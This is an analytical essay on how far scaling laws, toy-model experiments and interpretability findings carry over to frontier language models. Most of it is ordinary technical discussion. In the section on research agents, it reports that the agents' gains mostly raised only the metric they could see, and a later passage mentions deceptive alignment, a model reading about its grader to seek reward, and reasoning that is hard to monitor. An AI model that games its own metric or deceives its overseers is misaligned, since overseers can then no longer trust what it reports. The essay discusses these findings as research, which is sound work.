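where *p* is the number of parameters and *d* the number of training tokens. The first term, ε, is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model. Its exponent ι controls how fast this loss shrinks, so with ι = 0.35, doubling the parameters removes about a fifth of it. The third term does the same for data. Training takes roughly 6*pd* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget can use the formula to decide how to divide it between a larger model and more text.

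To make a forecast, researchers fit the five constants to small runs and then put in the large values of *p* and *d*. Suppose there is so much data that the third term vanishes, and the true law is 1.80 + 2.00/*u*^0.30, where *u* is the model's size divided by 4 million. A researcher instead fits 1.51 + 2.29/*u*^0.25:

| Parameters | 4 million | 8 million | 16 million | 32 million | 256 million | 40 billion |
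|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True loss (exponent 0.30) | 3.80 | 3.42 | 3.12 | 2.87 | 2.37 | 1.93 |
| Fitted loss (exponent 0.25) | 3.80 | 3.44 | 3.13 | 2.87 | 2.32 | 1.74 |

Over the four small sizes, the curves differ by about 0.01 at most, which ordinary noise could hide. At 40 billion parameters they differ by 0.19, and the forecast is lower than the loss of an infinitely large model. The fitted exponent and irreducible error are both wrong, but their effects nearly cancel at small sizes, and the small runs contain little information about either value.

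The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained over 400 models and used the results to design Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. Their data exponent was 0.366, compared with 0.2849 in the original fit. The original paper's text rounds 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself raises the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens. Even without the rounding, the original formula gives an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted one gives about 20. For the same budget, a developer following the original formula would train a model roughly half the size on nearly twice as much text.

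Hoffmann and colleagues had also reported a confidence interval so narrow that producing it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. One of them later explained that their fitting program had stopped too early. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) rechecked the chart and found an interval more than forty times as wide. The main conclusion, that model size and data should grow in proportion, still held. Hoffmann and colleagues had also reached it by two other methods, which gave the 20 tokens per parameter they used for Chinchilla.

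### Small models need more tuning

Lourie and colleagues argue that poor tuning usually explains why many researchers had concluded that scaling laws are unreliable below about 100 million parameters. They fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked it at 67 and 134 million, and tested it at 268 million. At each size they trained models with randomly chosen hyperparameters and kept the best results.

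With four configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the law still could not be estimated reliably, and with 64 it was clear but extrapolated poorly. It became accurate only with 256. Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters, for example with or without the embeddings, each gave a reasonable law. Lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) towards the end of training made the forecasts much more precise, but a recognisable law appeared without it.

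Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random configurations therefore has about a 28% chance of getting that close at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. The small models will usually look worse than they are, which exaggerates the benefit of size. A comparison between two designs can go wrong in the same way, since one may win only because it happened to get better settings.

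Lourie and colleagues also estimated the effective number of hyperparameters, which is the number of independent directions in the settings that really affect the loss near the best point. This number fell to about one as the models grew. In their analysis, the expected error from *M* random trials shrinks like *M*^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number. Quadrupling the trials therefore halves the error when γ is 4 and cuts it to a sixteenth when γ is 1. This means it makes sense to do most of the searching on small models, where each trial also takes the least compute. When data grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

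### Where to put the normalisation layers

As a test, Lourie and colleagues revisited where to put the normalisation layers in a transformer, a question that had once occupied researchers for nearly three years. These layers rescale activations to keep them in a stable range. The original design put them after each block's output is added back to its input (post-norm), while most later models put them before the block (pre-norm). The team trained 1,151 post-norm and 384 pre-norm models at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as five runs at one billion parameters.

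Post-norm was harder to tune at every size. Even at 134 million parameters, many of its configurations clustered around a poor loss, while pre-norm's moved towards the best loss. Pre-norm also scaled better over the sizes tested. In forecasts for larger models, pre-norm stayed ahead if both designs were assumed to have the same irreducible error, but post-norm eventually overtook it if each could have its own.

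Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and performed better where they had data. That judgement is reasonable, but they already knew that the field had chosen pre-norm, and the fitted curves alone would not have shown which design was better. When they repeated the fit on separate samples of 128 runs per size, the estimated irreducible error varied widely, so they advise against choosing a design by its extrapolated loss. They also tried to model how the best hyperparameters change with size, without consistent success.

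### Carrying settings over to a larger model

The best learning rate for a small network can be far too high for a wide one. A unit in a hidden layer adds up its weighted inputs, and the number of inputs equals the layer's width. Adam, the most common variant of gradient descent, changes every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. If each change has the same sign as its input and the inputs are about 1 in magnitude, one step at a learning rate of 0.001 moves the unit's output by about 0.26 at width 256 but by about 4.1 at width 4,096.

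Maximal update parametrisation (μP) corrects for this by dividing the learning rate of the hidden layers by their width. It does not change the embedding layer's rate, because looking up a symbol involves no sum over the width. It also changes the starting values of the last layer and the scaling of attention. These changes are meant to make one training step change the activations by the same amount at any width, so that a developer can tune a narrow model and copy its settings to a wide one.

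*Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports the original evidence. Settings from a 13-million-parameter model improved on the published results for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters. Copying settings without μP made training diverge. Settings from a 40-million-parameter model also improved on the published results for the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, and the search took 7% of the compute needed to train the large model. However, the new model also used a different form of attention and more precise arithmetic than the original GPT-3, which weakens the comparison.

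Later work supports the practice more than the theory. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the weight changes line up with the inputs and found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, a particular form of weight decay keeps the changes similar across widths. A gentler start to training largely replaced μP. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and the standard set-up, and found that raising the embedding layer's learning rate gave nearly all the benefit.

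Developers can instead fit a formula for the best learning rate and extrapolate it. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted one using models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. In their formula, the best rate falls by about 14% when model size doubles and by about 22% when the data doubles. They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and the formula's rate gave clearly better benchmark scores than μP did. They also found no gain from giving the embedding layer its own rate, which is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's result. The results may differ because Zhou and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models, while Kalra and Barkeshli trained standard transformers.

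μP also needs a new derivation when the architecture changes, as Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *GQA-μP* for a memory-saving form of attention. Lourie and colleagues suggest that several transfer methods work reasonably well because large models are less sensitive to their settings in the first place. If so, a successful transfer is only modest evidence for the theory behind it.

### Forecasts of the final loss

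The best evidence that small runs can predict large ones is a forecast that researchers registered in advance. The model card for Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes a family of language models built to test scaling laws. Marin predicted the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run itself.

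Fitting the standard Chinchilla formula is not enough to get this result. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for the seven largest Delphi runs. Marin's own forecast was off by 0.018 nats (a unit of loss) on average, while a plain fit of the formula was off by 0.149. Correcting the plain fit with a general-purpose prediction model reduced its error to 0.009, but that forecast came after the runs had finished. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports poor forecasts from the Chinchilla formula across a 50-fold gap in compute, and worse ones across larger gaps.

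*Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the whole loss curve as well as its end point. If the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed and the training settings scale suitably, the curves for different model sizes have nearly the same shape after rescaling. Using smaller models that took at least 130 times less compute, Bu, Han and colleagues forecast the final loss of a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters to within 0.3%. However, the forecast was retrospective, and it also used the first three checkpoints of the large run and Microsoft's own formula for the final loss.

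Percentages like these make the forecasts look slightly more accurate than they are, because most of the loss is irreducible. Microsoft's formula predicts a loss of about 0.80 for the large model, of which 0.70 is the constant term. An error of 0.3% in the total is therefore about 2% of the reducible part. That is still accurate, because the error is small compared with the drop of about 0.15 that the formula predicts between the largest of the small models and the full one.

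Developers also use these ladders of small models to test changes to their training recipe. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing every proposed change at each size and calculating how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. If the old recipe needs 120 units of compute and the new one needs 100, the change is 1.2 times as efficient. The developers then look at how this ratio changes with size. Because data is limited, the final run uses some text several times, while a short run on the full dataset would not repeat any. The developers therefore cut down the small models' datasets until the number of repetitions matched.

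### Skills and training data

Developers care about what a model can do, and loss predicts that imperfectly. Lourie and colleagues cite their own 2025 finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On others, performance jumps suddenly, falls as models grow, or falls and then recovers. But Bu and colleagues found that accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, follows a smooth law after a suitable transformation. Marin also forecasts scores in general knowledge, coding and mathematics, using a separate two-step method.

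Researchers who only want to compare two model designs don't need to forecast skills. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data have about the same skills when their losses are equal, even if their size and architecture differ. Pre-norm and post-norm models fitted this pattern on several simple benchmarks. A design that reaches every loss with less compute is therefore the better choice, whatever skills come with that loss. But the argument fails when the data changes, because a model trained mainly on code and one trained mainly on novels can have equal losses and very different skills. Lourie and colleagues therefore limit their method to research on models, and say small experiments can guide research on data only to a limited extent.

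Companies nevertheless use small training runs to choose data for large ones. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show that this can easily lead to the wrong choice. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on a public web dataset and on a version of it with more duplicates removed. The original dataset gave better results at one common learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates did better at a slightly higher one. Data teams usually compare datasets under identical settings to be fair, but the team that trains the large model will tune the settings to whichever dataset it receives.

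Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with a single training step. With learning rate η, the step changes the validation loss by about −η*a* + η²*b*/2, where *a* measures how well the training data points the model in the right direction and *b* measures how much the step overshoots. Suppose dataset A has *a* = 1 and *b* = 8, while dataset B has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 2. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss more than B does (0.0096 versus 0.0079). At η = 0.1, B lowers it more (0.07 versus 0.06). The overshoot matters less as the learning rate shrinks, so at a tiny rate the ranking depends on *a* alone.

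They therefore recommend training the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual, even though this produces worse models. They tested this on 23 datasets, comparing the small model's ranking with that of a billion-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset. The rankings disagreed badly at the usual rate, but their correlation was above 0.95 at the lower one. This is an impressive improvement from a simple change. However, the larger model was still small by current standards, and the rankings were based on the loss on one fixed collection of text, so the top-ranked dataset may not be the best one for teaching mathematics.

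### Five-minute runs and research agents

AI research agents now also use short training runs to search for improvements. In 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program in which a language model repeatedly edits the code that trains a small network, runs it for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the validation score improves. An agent can try about 300 edits in 25 hours on one GPU.

In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such loops on four tasks, mostly with Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent. To check whether the improvements were real, they measured the resulting systems on related tests that the agent never saw. In the pretraining task, the agent tried to lower the loss of a 124-million-parameter model on web text, and the researchers then tested the model on other text.

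| Task | Gain on the agent's own metric | Share that appeared in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.142 nats | 41% |
| Following instructions | 8.9 points | 46% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 11.7 points | 38% |
| Writing prompts | 9.4 points | 49% |

These shares are rough, because a real improvement in following instructions may not raise a general knowledge score by the same number of points. But much of the shortfall was avoidable. Over time, the agents edited different lines of code but kept making the same few kinds of change. He and colleagues made the agent favour neglected kinds of change, blocked near-repeats, and undid edits when the audit score fell too far behind. The average share rose from 44% to 79%, with almost no loss on the agent's own metric. On a third set of tests, which no part of the system had used, it rose from 41% to 74%.

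Most of what the unmodified agents appeared to learn from hundreds of experiments raised only the visible metric. He and colleagues compared them with a baseline that drew edits at random from a pool the language model had written at the start, so it could not learn from its results. The baseline gained only about half as much on the visible metric, but 74% to 81% of its gain appeared in the audit. Multiplying its visible gain by the share that appeared in the audit gives about 0.057 nats for pretraining, compared with 0.058 for the agent. On the other three tasks, the agent's audited gain was only 7% to 23% larger than the baseline's.

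The audits tested the same small systems on other data, so they don't show whether an edit would help a larger model. It might not, because the agents strongly preferred changes to the optimiser and learning rate. Small models are unusually sensitive to those settings, and the best values shift with model size and training length. An edit that improves a five-minute run may only provide better settings for a run of that length, and it would have to improve results again on a series of increasingly large models before a developer could rely on it.

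## What justifies applying a finding from a small task to a frontier model?

A finding from a small task can justify a hypothesis about a frontier model, but confirming it requires evidence from a large model. Before that evidence exists, the hypothesis is more plausible the more alike the two settings are. The small runs used to fit a scaling law differ from the final run mainly in compute, while a network trained on Sokoban differs from a chatbot in nearly every respect. Researchers developed the idea of superposition in a toy network and then applied it to language models for years. This case shows that a toy result can be correct and still mislead people about larger networks.

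### Four kinds of validity

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat the problem as one of cause and effect. A developer has a training recipe ψ, which covers the architecture, the data, the settings and the random seeds. She wants to know what a change *a*, such as adding mathematical text, would do to an outcome *y*, such as a reasoning score. The effect is

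τ = E[*y*(*a*) | ψ] − E[*y*(∅) | ψ],

the average outcome with the change minus the average without it, for that particular recipe. The ideal experiment would train the frontier model both ways, several times. Since nobody can afford this, researchers estimate τ from something that takes less compute, and every substitute relies on assumptions that may be false.

König and colleagues sort these assumptions using four terms from the social sciences. Statistical validity means the estimate is reliable given the number of runs. Internal validity means the change caused the difference. For example, newer architectures often score higher, but their developers also trained them on newer data. External validity means the effect also holds for the recipe of interest. Construct validity means the experiment's change and outcome are the ones the research question is about.

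A researcher who can train 200 networks and change one thing at a time should have little trouble with statistical and internal validity. Training a smaller model with the same recipe mainly threatens external validity. Replacing the change or outcome of interest with a more convenient one threatens construct validity, even in a full-sized model.

To find out how much private text a model would leak, privacy researchers often fine-tune a pretrained model on that text, going over it several times. In pretraining, a model typically sees a text once and soon forgets it if it came early in training. Repetition increases memorisation, so these experiments tend to overstate the leakage. A developer who relies on them may sacrifice performance for protection that the model doesn't need. Using a larger model would not fix this, because the experiment would still measure the effect of a different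 kind of training.

An inference from CoinRun can fail in a similar way. Agents rarely missed the coin once it was placed randomly in a few training levels, but a little more variety in training may not stop a frontier agent from learning the wrong goal. The original comparison has good internal validity because the researchers changed only where the coin was. Its external validity is already doubtful among small games, which differed widely in how many randomised levels the agents needed.

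Construct validity is the bigger problem. In CoinRun, moving the coin added variety that penalised the wrong goal. For a language model, adding variety usually means adding tasks, and these don't penalise the model for satisfying its grader. Training a larger CoinRun agent would not reveal this difference.

König and colleagues stress that experiments on small models can't establish their own external validity, so someone has to check the result at a larger scale. Researchers can do this without hundreds of large training runs, but the alternatives also have weaknesses. They can compare models that other people have already trained, although these differ in many ways at once and developers often keep the details secret. They can also run many small experiments inside a single training run. To measure memorisation, for instance, they can train on a random subset of documents and compare the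 model's loss on those with its loss on the rest. All the documents in the subset affect the same parameters, so training on one may change the result for another. This design also needs a separate outcome for each document, which makes it hard to use for a question about the whole model, such as what goal it has.

Findings from small tasks are harder to apply to a frontier model than findings from what König and colleagues call a proxy model, which follows the original recipe with less compute. A transformer trained on modular arithmetic follows a different recipe, so a finding from it applies to a chatbot only if it still holds when the model, data and outcome all change.

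### What it means for a mechanism to carry over

Claims about internal mechanisms are also hard to transfer, because it isn't obvious when two models have "the same" circuit. A finding such as "the third head in layer 5 does this" can't be applied directly to another model, since the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five respects in which mechanisms could match, and uses induction heads as a promising example.

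| Axis | What two models would share | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A component that does the same job | They appear in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | When it forms during training | They follow similar paths during training |
| Positional | Its layer, or its relative depth | They tend to occur at similar relative depths |
| Relational | How it interacts with other components | They work with a head that looks back one token |
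| Configurational | Where it lies in the space of weights or activations | None given |

Trott tested some of these on a simpler component, heads that attend to the token just before the current one. The test used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, with nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, Trott measured the average share of each head's attention that went to the previous token in sentences from ten English stories. A head that gave it 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% at four successive positions would score 0.75.

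In Trott's study, strong previous-token heads consistently formed after around 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in the highest score. In larger models, the heads formed earlier and faster and reached higher scores. The heads' position varied more than their timing. Conditions were close to ideal, because all the models came from one family and had the same training data. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, which isn't enough to show what function they served in the models.

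The arithmetic findings are easier to interpret if we separate what a circuit computes from how it develops during training. Some language models also represent numbers with waves, so part of what the grokking circuit computes seems to carry over to them. There is much less evidence that it develops in the same way. The claim that the grokking circuit also exists in language models could therefore be roughly right about what the circuit computes but wrong about how it arose.

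### The case for starting small

Researchers who study small networks often hear that their results prove nothing about language models, and they usually respond with a comparison to biology. Mendel used peas because he could cross them and count the results, and medical researchers use mice even though many treatments that work in mice fail in people. Similarly, a small network lets researchers learn what a full explanation looks like before they ask which parts of it hold at scale.

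This is a good argument for doing the experiments, but it doesn't justify applying their results to a frontier model without further tests. Doctors don't prescribe a drug to people based on mouse experiments alone, and mice are informative partly because they share so much of their biology with humans. An arithmetic network and a chatbot share gradient descent and often the basic architecture, but hardly any training data.

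In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the case by analogy with physics. Physicists can solve the equations for the hydrogen atom exactly, and they use the solution to think about atoms whose equations they can't solve. Simon and colleagues see simple networks whose training can be solved as deep learning's counterpart to hydrogen. They hope to build a theory called learning mechanics, which would predict overall quantities such as loss and explain how training produces them.

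One of their solvable cases is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices in a row and does nothing else. The smallest version has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and outputs *abx* when the correct answer is *sx*. If *a* and *b* start out equal and training minimises the squared error in very small steps, their product *u* = *ab* changes at the rate

d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*).

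At first *u* is tiny, so it barely changes. It then grows quickly and levels off at *s*. Starting from *u* = 0.001, it gets halfway to *s* = 4 at time 1.04, and halfway to *s* = 1 at time 3.45. A larger network of this kind, with suitable data and starting values, learns many such patterns separately, starting with the strongest, each after a flat period. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, and the solvable case suggests a cause.

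Simon and colleagues also point to signs that models' internal representations become more similar as the models grow and improve, even between vision and language models. If this convergence is real, it is a reason to expect findings to carry over, although they note that the amount observed depends on how researchers measure similarity.

Their case has limits. The "lazy" networks from the grokking research are also solvable, but they can't learn new features, so they make learning appear to need more data than it does. Simon and colleagues also expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. That is a reason for caution when reasoning in the other direction, from a handcrafted task to a realistic network.

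### Has the theory helped, and is the data missing?

Lawrence Chan's *Quick Paper Review* finds a stronger case for the existence of some theory than for its usefulness. Chan argues that learning mechanics has so far mostly explained what people already knew. The main exception is the set of rules for carrying training settings over to larger models, and even these could have come from experiments or a simple toy model. Engineers who build language models told Chan that the academic theory had not helped them. Learning mechanics also does not aim to work out the algorithm inside a particular network, which someone auditing a model would want to know.

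A commenter on the review suggested instead that if a sophisticated theory of learning still explains little about frontier models, the missing complexity may be in the data. Writing Ruby code is plainly more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine. This similarity presumably affects how well training on one task helps with another, but nobody has a principled way to calculate it from the three loss functions alone.

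Chan was not persuaded. A 2016 result had already shown that ordinary networks can fit random labels, from which they can't generalise, so any theory of generalisation had to take account of what the network was learning. The learner matters too, since some systems won't generalise however good their data is. And if a theory of learning hasn't been useful, it is unclear why a theory of data would be. Simon and colleagues answer that both are necessary.

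That seems right in general, but the commenter's point is especially relevant to small tasks, because they often differ from frontier training most in their data. The regression transformers, for example, were trained on nothing like ordinary text. To test whether a small result will carry over, a researcher should therefore make the toy data more realistic as well as the network larger.

### Failures that need a capable model

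Some of the most worrying alignment failures require a model to have concepts such as training, being watched or what its designers want, and a network that adds numbers modulo 113 has none of these. Deceptive alignment, for example, requires a model to understand that training could change its goal, so researchers who built toy versions had to program that knowledge in. Success in "aligning" an arithmetic network is therefore very weak evidence that the same technique would work on a model that can reason about its overseers.

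Some experiments are impossible with a small network. In the study of reward-seeking, o3 read documents about its grader, which a gridworld agent can't do. König and colleagues argue more generally that small models can't reveal a behaviour that appears only above a certain scale.

The objection doesn't apply to every failure. The CoinRun agent learned a wrong goal without representing that it was in training, and models with half a billion parameters can show emergent misalignment. Researchers can also study some components of deception separately, such as how networks plan or how long an old goal survives new training, in systems that can't deceive anyone. The results may still not predict how a model with all the components behaves.

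One proposed compromise is to study a property in a toy system, where researchers can define it precisely, and then use transparency tools to look for it in a large model. In Sokoban, this would mean turning "the network has a plan" into a description of the network's activations, then looking for activations that fit that description in a language-model agent. The description would have to be general enough to apply to both, because the Sokoban network stores its plan on a grid that matches the board and a language model has no such grid.

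Finding the structure in the large model would be valuable evidence, especially if editing the structure changed the model's behaviour as expected. Failing to find it would be much weaker evidence, because the large model might have the property in another form, or the tool might miss it, as tools often did when researchers planted the same behaviour in different ways.

The need for such checks is growing. Lindsey notes that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that read a model's activations could help, but their designers have to assume something about how networks store concepts. For several years, the leading assumption was superposition.

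### The toy model of superposition

A network uses superposition if it represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic built a toy model to show when this pays off. The network receives a list *x* of feature values, compresses it into a shorter list *Wx*, and tries to reconstruct the original as

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*),

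where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)², where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Features are sparse if they are rarely active (above zero).

The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and a network that can store only one number. The network can store one feature perfectly and always output the average for the other. Or it can store both in the same number by subtracting the second from the first. In that case, if the first feature is 0.6 and the second is inactive, the network stores 0.6 and correctly reconstructs 0.6 and 0. If the values are 0.6 and 0.4, it stores 0.2 and reconstructs 0.2 and 0, so both are wrong by 0.4. This unwanted effect of one feature on another is called interference.

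If each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other, the average loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4 for keeping one and *p*²/3 for sharing:

| How often each feature is active | 100% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from keeping one feature | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| Loss from sharing the space | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is better when the features are active less than about 57% of the time. When they are active 1% of the time, its loss is about a hundredth as large, because the two features almost never occur together.

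Most concepts are absent from most sentences, so language models seemed likely to use superposition too. This would also explain puzzling observations, such as a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If the network had packed unrelated concepts into the same neurons, studying its neurons one at a time would not separate them. Researchers responded either by designing networks that discourage superposition or by developing methods to extract the hidden features, as *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* describes.

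The best-known extraction method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Its training penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the use of too many directions. In 2023, researchers used one to split 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, which a human judge found much easier to interpret than the neurons.

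Chan says the toy models of superposition have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one frontier lab uses variants of sparse autoencoders in production. This may be the clearest case of a toy network influencing work on frontier models. But the usefulness of sparse autoencoders is only modest evidence for superposition, the idea that inspired them, because a method that finds common patterns in activations could be helpful whether or not the network had packed unrelated concepts into its neurons.

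### Neurons that are easier to read than expected

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find one of the original examples in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The network seemed to store information about cars across several dog neurons for later use. Re-examination showed that no later neuron recovers the information from that combination.

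Cammarata also retrained the network with newer architectural features but the same size and data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to between 99% and 100%. This comparison is useful because superposition should depend on the network's capacity, which had not changed.

A more direct test compared versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks represented broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than combinations of unrelated ones. Larger networks had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

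The difference is plausibly due to the toy model's data. The basic version uses independent features, so the network has no broader category to use when it can't represent every feature separately. Real sports cars and taxis share many features, so one neuron can cover both with little loss. If this is right, the toy model's result is correct for its own data, but that data lacks a kind of structure that matters in real data.

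Neurons in language models also look more readable than they once did. In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparently unrelated jobs turned out to be extensions of one another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the minimum activation counted and on what qualifies as one job.

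Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was active for both a question about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels, so it looks like a mixture of unrelated concepts when judged by its inputs. But both times its output was the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

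The old and new results therefore conflict less than they appear to. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by a generous measure. That project studied different models with weaker tools, and earlier researchers generally studied what makes a neuron active. Part of the disagreement is about what König and colleagues call construct validity, because "interpretable" meant different things in the old and new work.

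### What the neuron findings change

The new findings seriously weaken the claim that researchers must untangle a large network before they can learn anything from its neurons. The toy model's result still holds, since it follows from the model's own assumptions. The findings leave open whether superposition occurs in other parts of a language model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons, because the residual stream has more need for compression and superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

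The toy model's design fits this view. Its compressed layer has no activation function such as ReLU, which makes it more like a residual stream than a layer of neurons. Researchers may have applied a sound result to the wrong part of the network.

Readable neurons also don't make a model easy to understand. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, even though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Researchers who know what each neuron does still have to explain how the neurons work together to produce an answer.

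A larger model may take more work to interpret because it leaves a researcher with far more neurons to examine for each token, even if they are a smaller share of the total. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that a model needs only a small share of its neurons at any moment. In the mixture-of-experts model they tested, keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

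Sparse autoencoders can still be useful too. Researchers can apply them to the residual stream, where superposition remains plausible, and judge them by whether they help with a particular job. But the methods also share the assumption that directions in a model's activations correspond to concepts, which has its own problems. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering direction that produced four different behaviours depending on how strongly it was applied. In another experiment, two directions each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third. These results show that a direction's effect at one strength is an unreliable guide to its effect at another, but not how often such directions occur naturally, because Hewitt deliberately searched for them.

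Anthropic has moved away from trying to break whole models into interpretable parts. Lindsey attributes the change mainly to the need for methods that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, so the change isn't a judgment about superposition. The evidence about neurons comes almost entirely from open models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether the same methods work on the unpublished architectures that frontier labs use.
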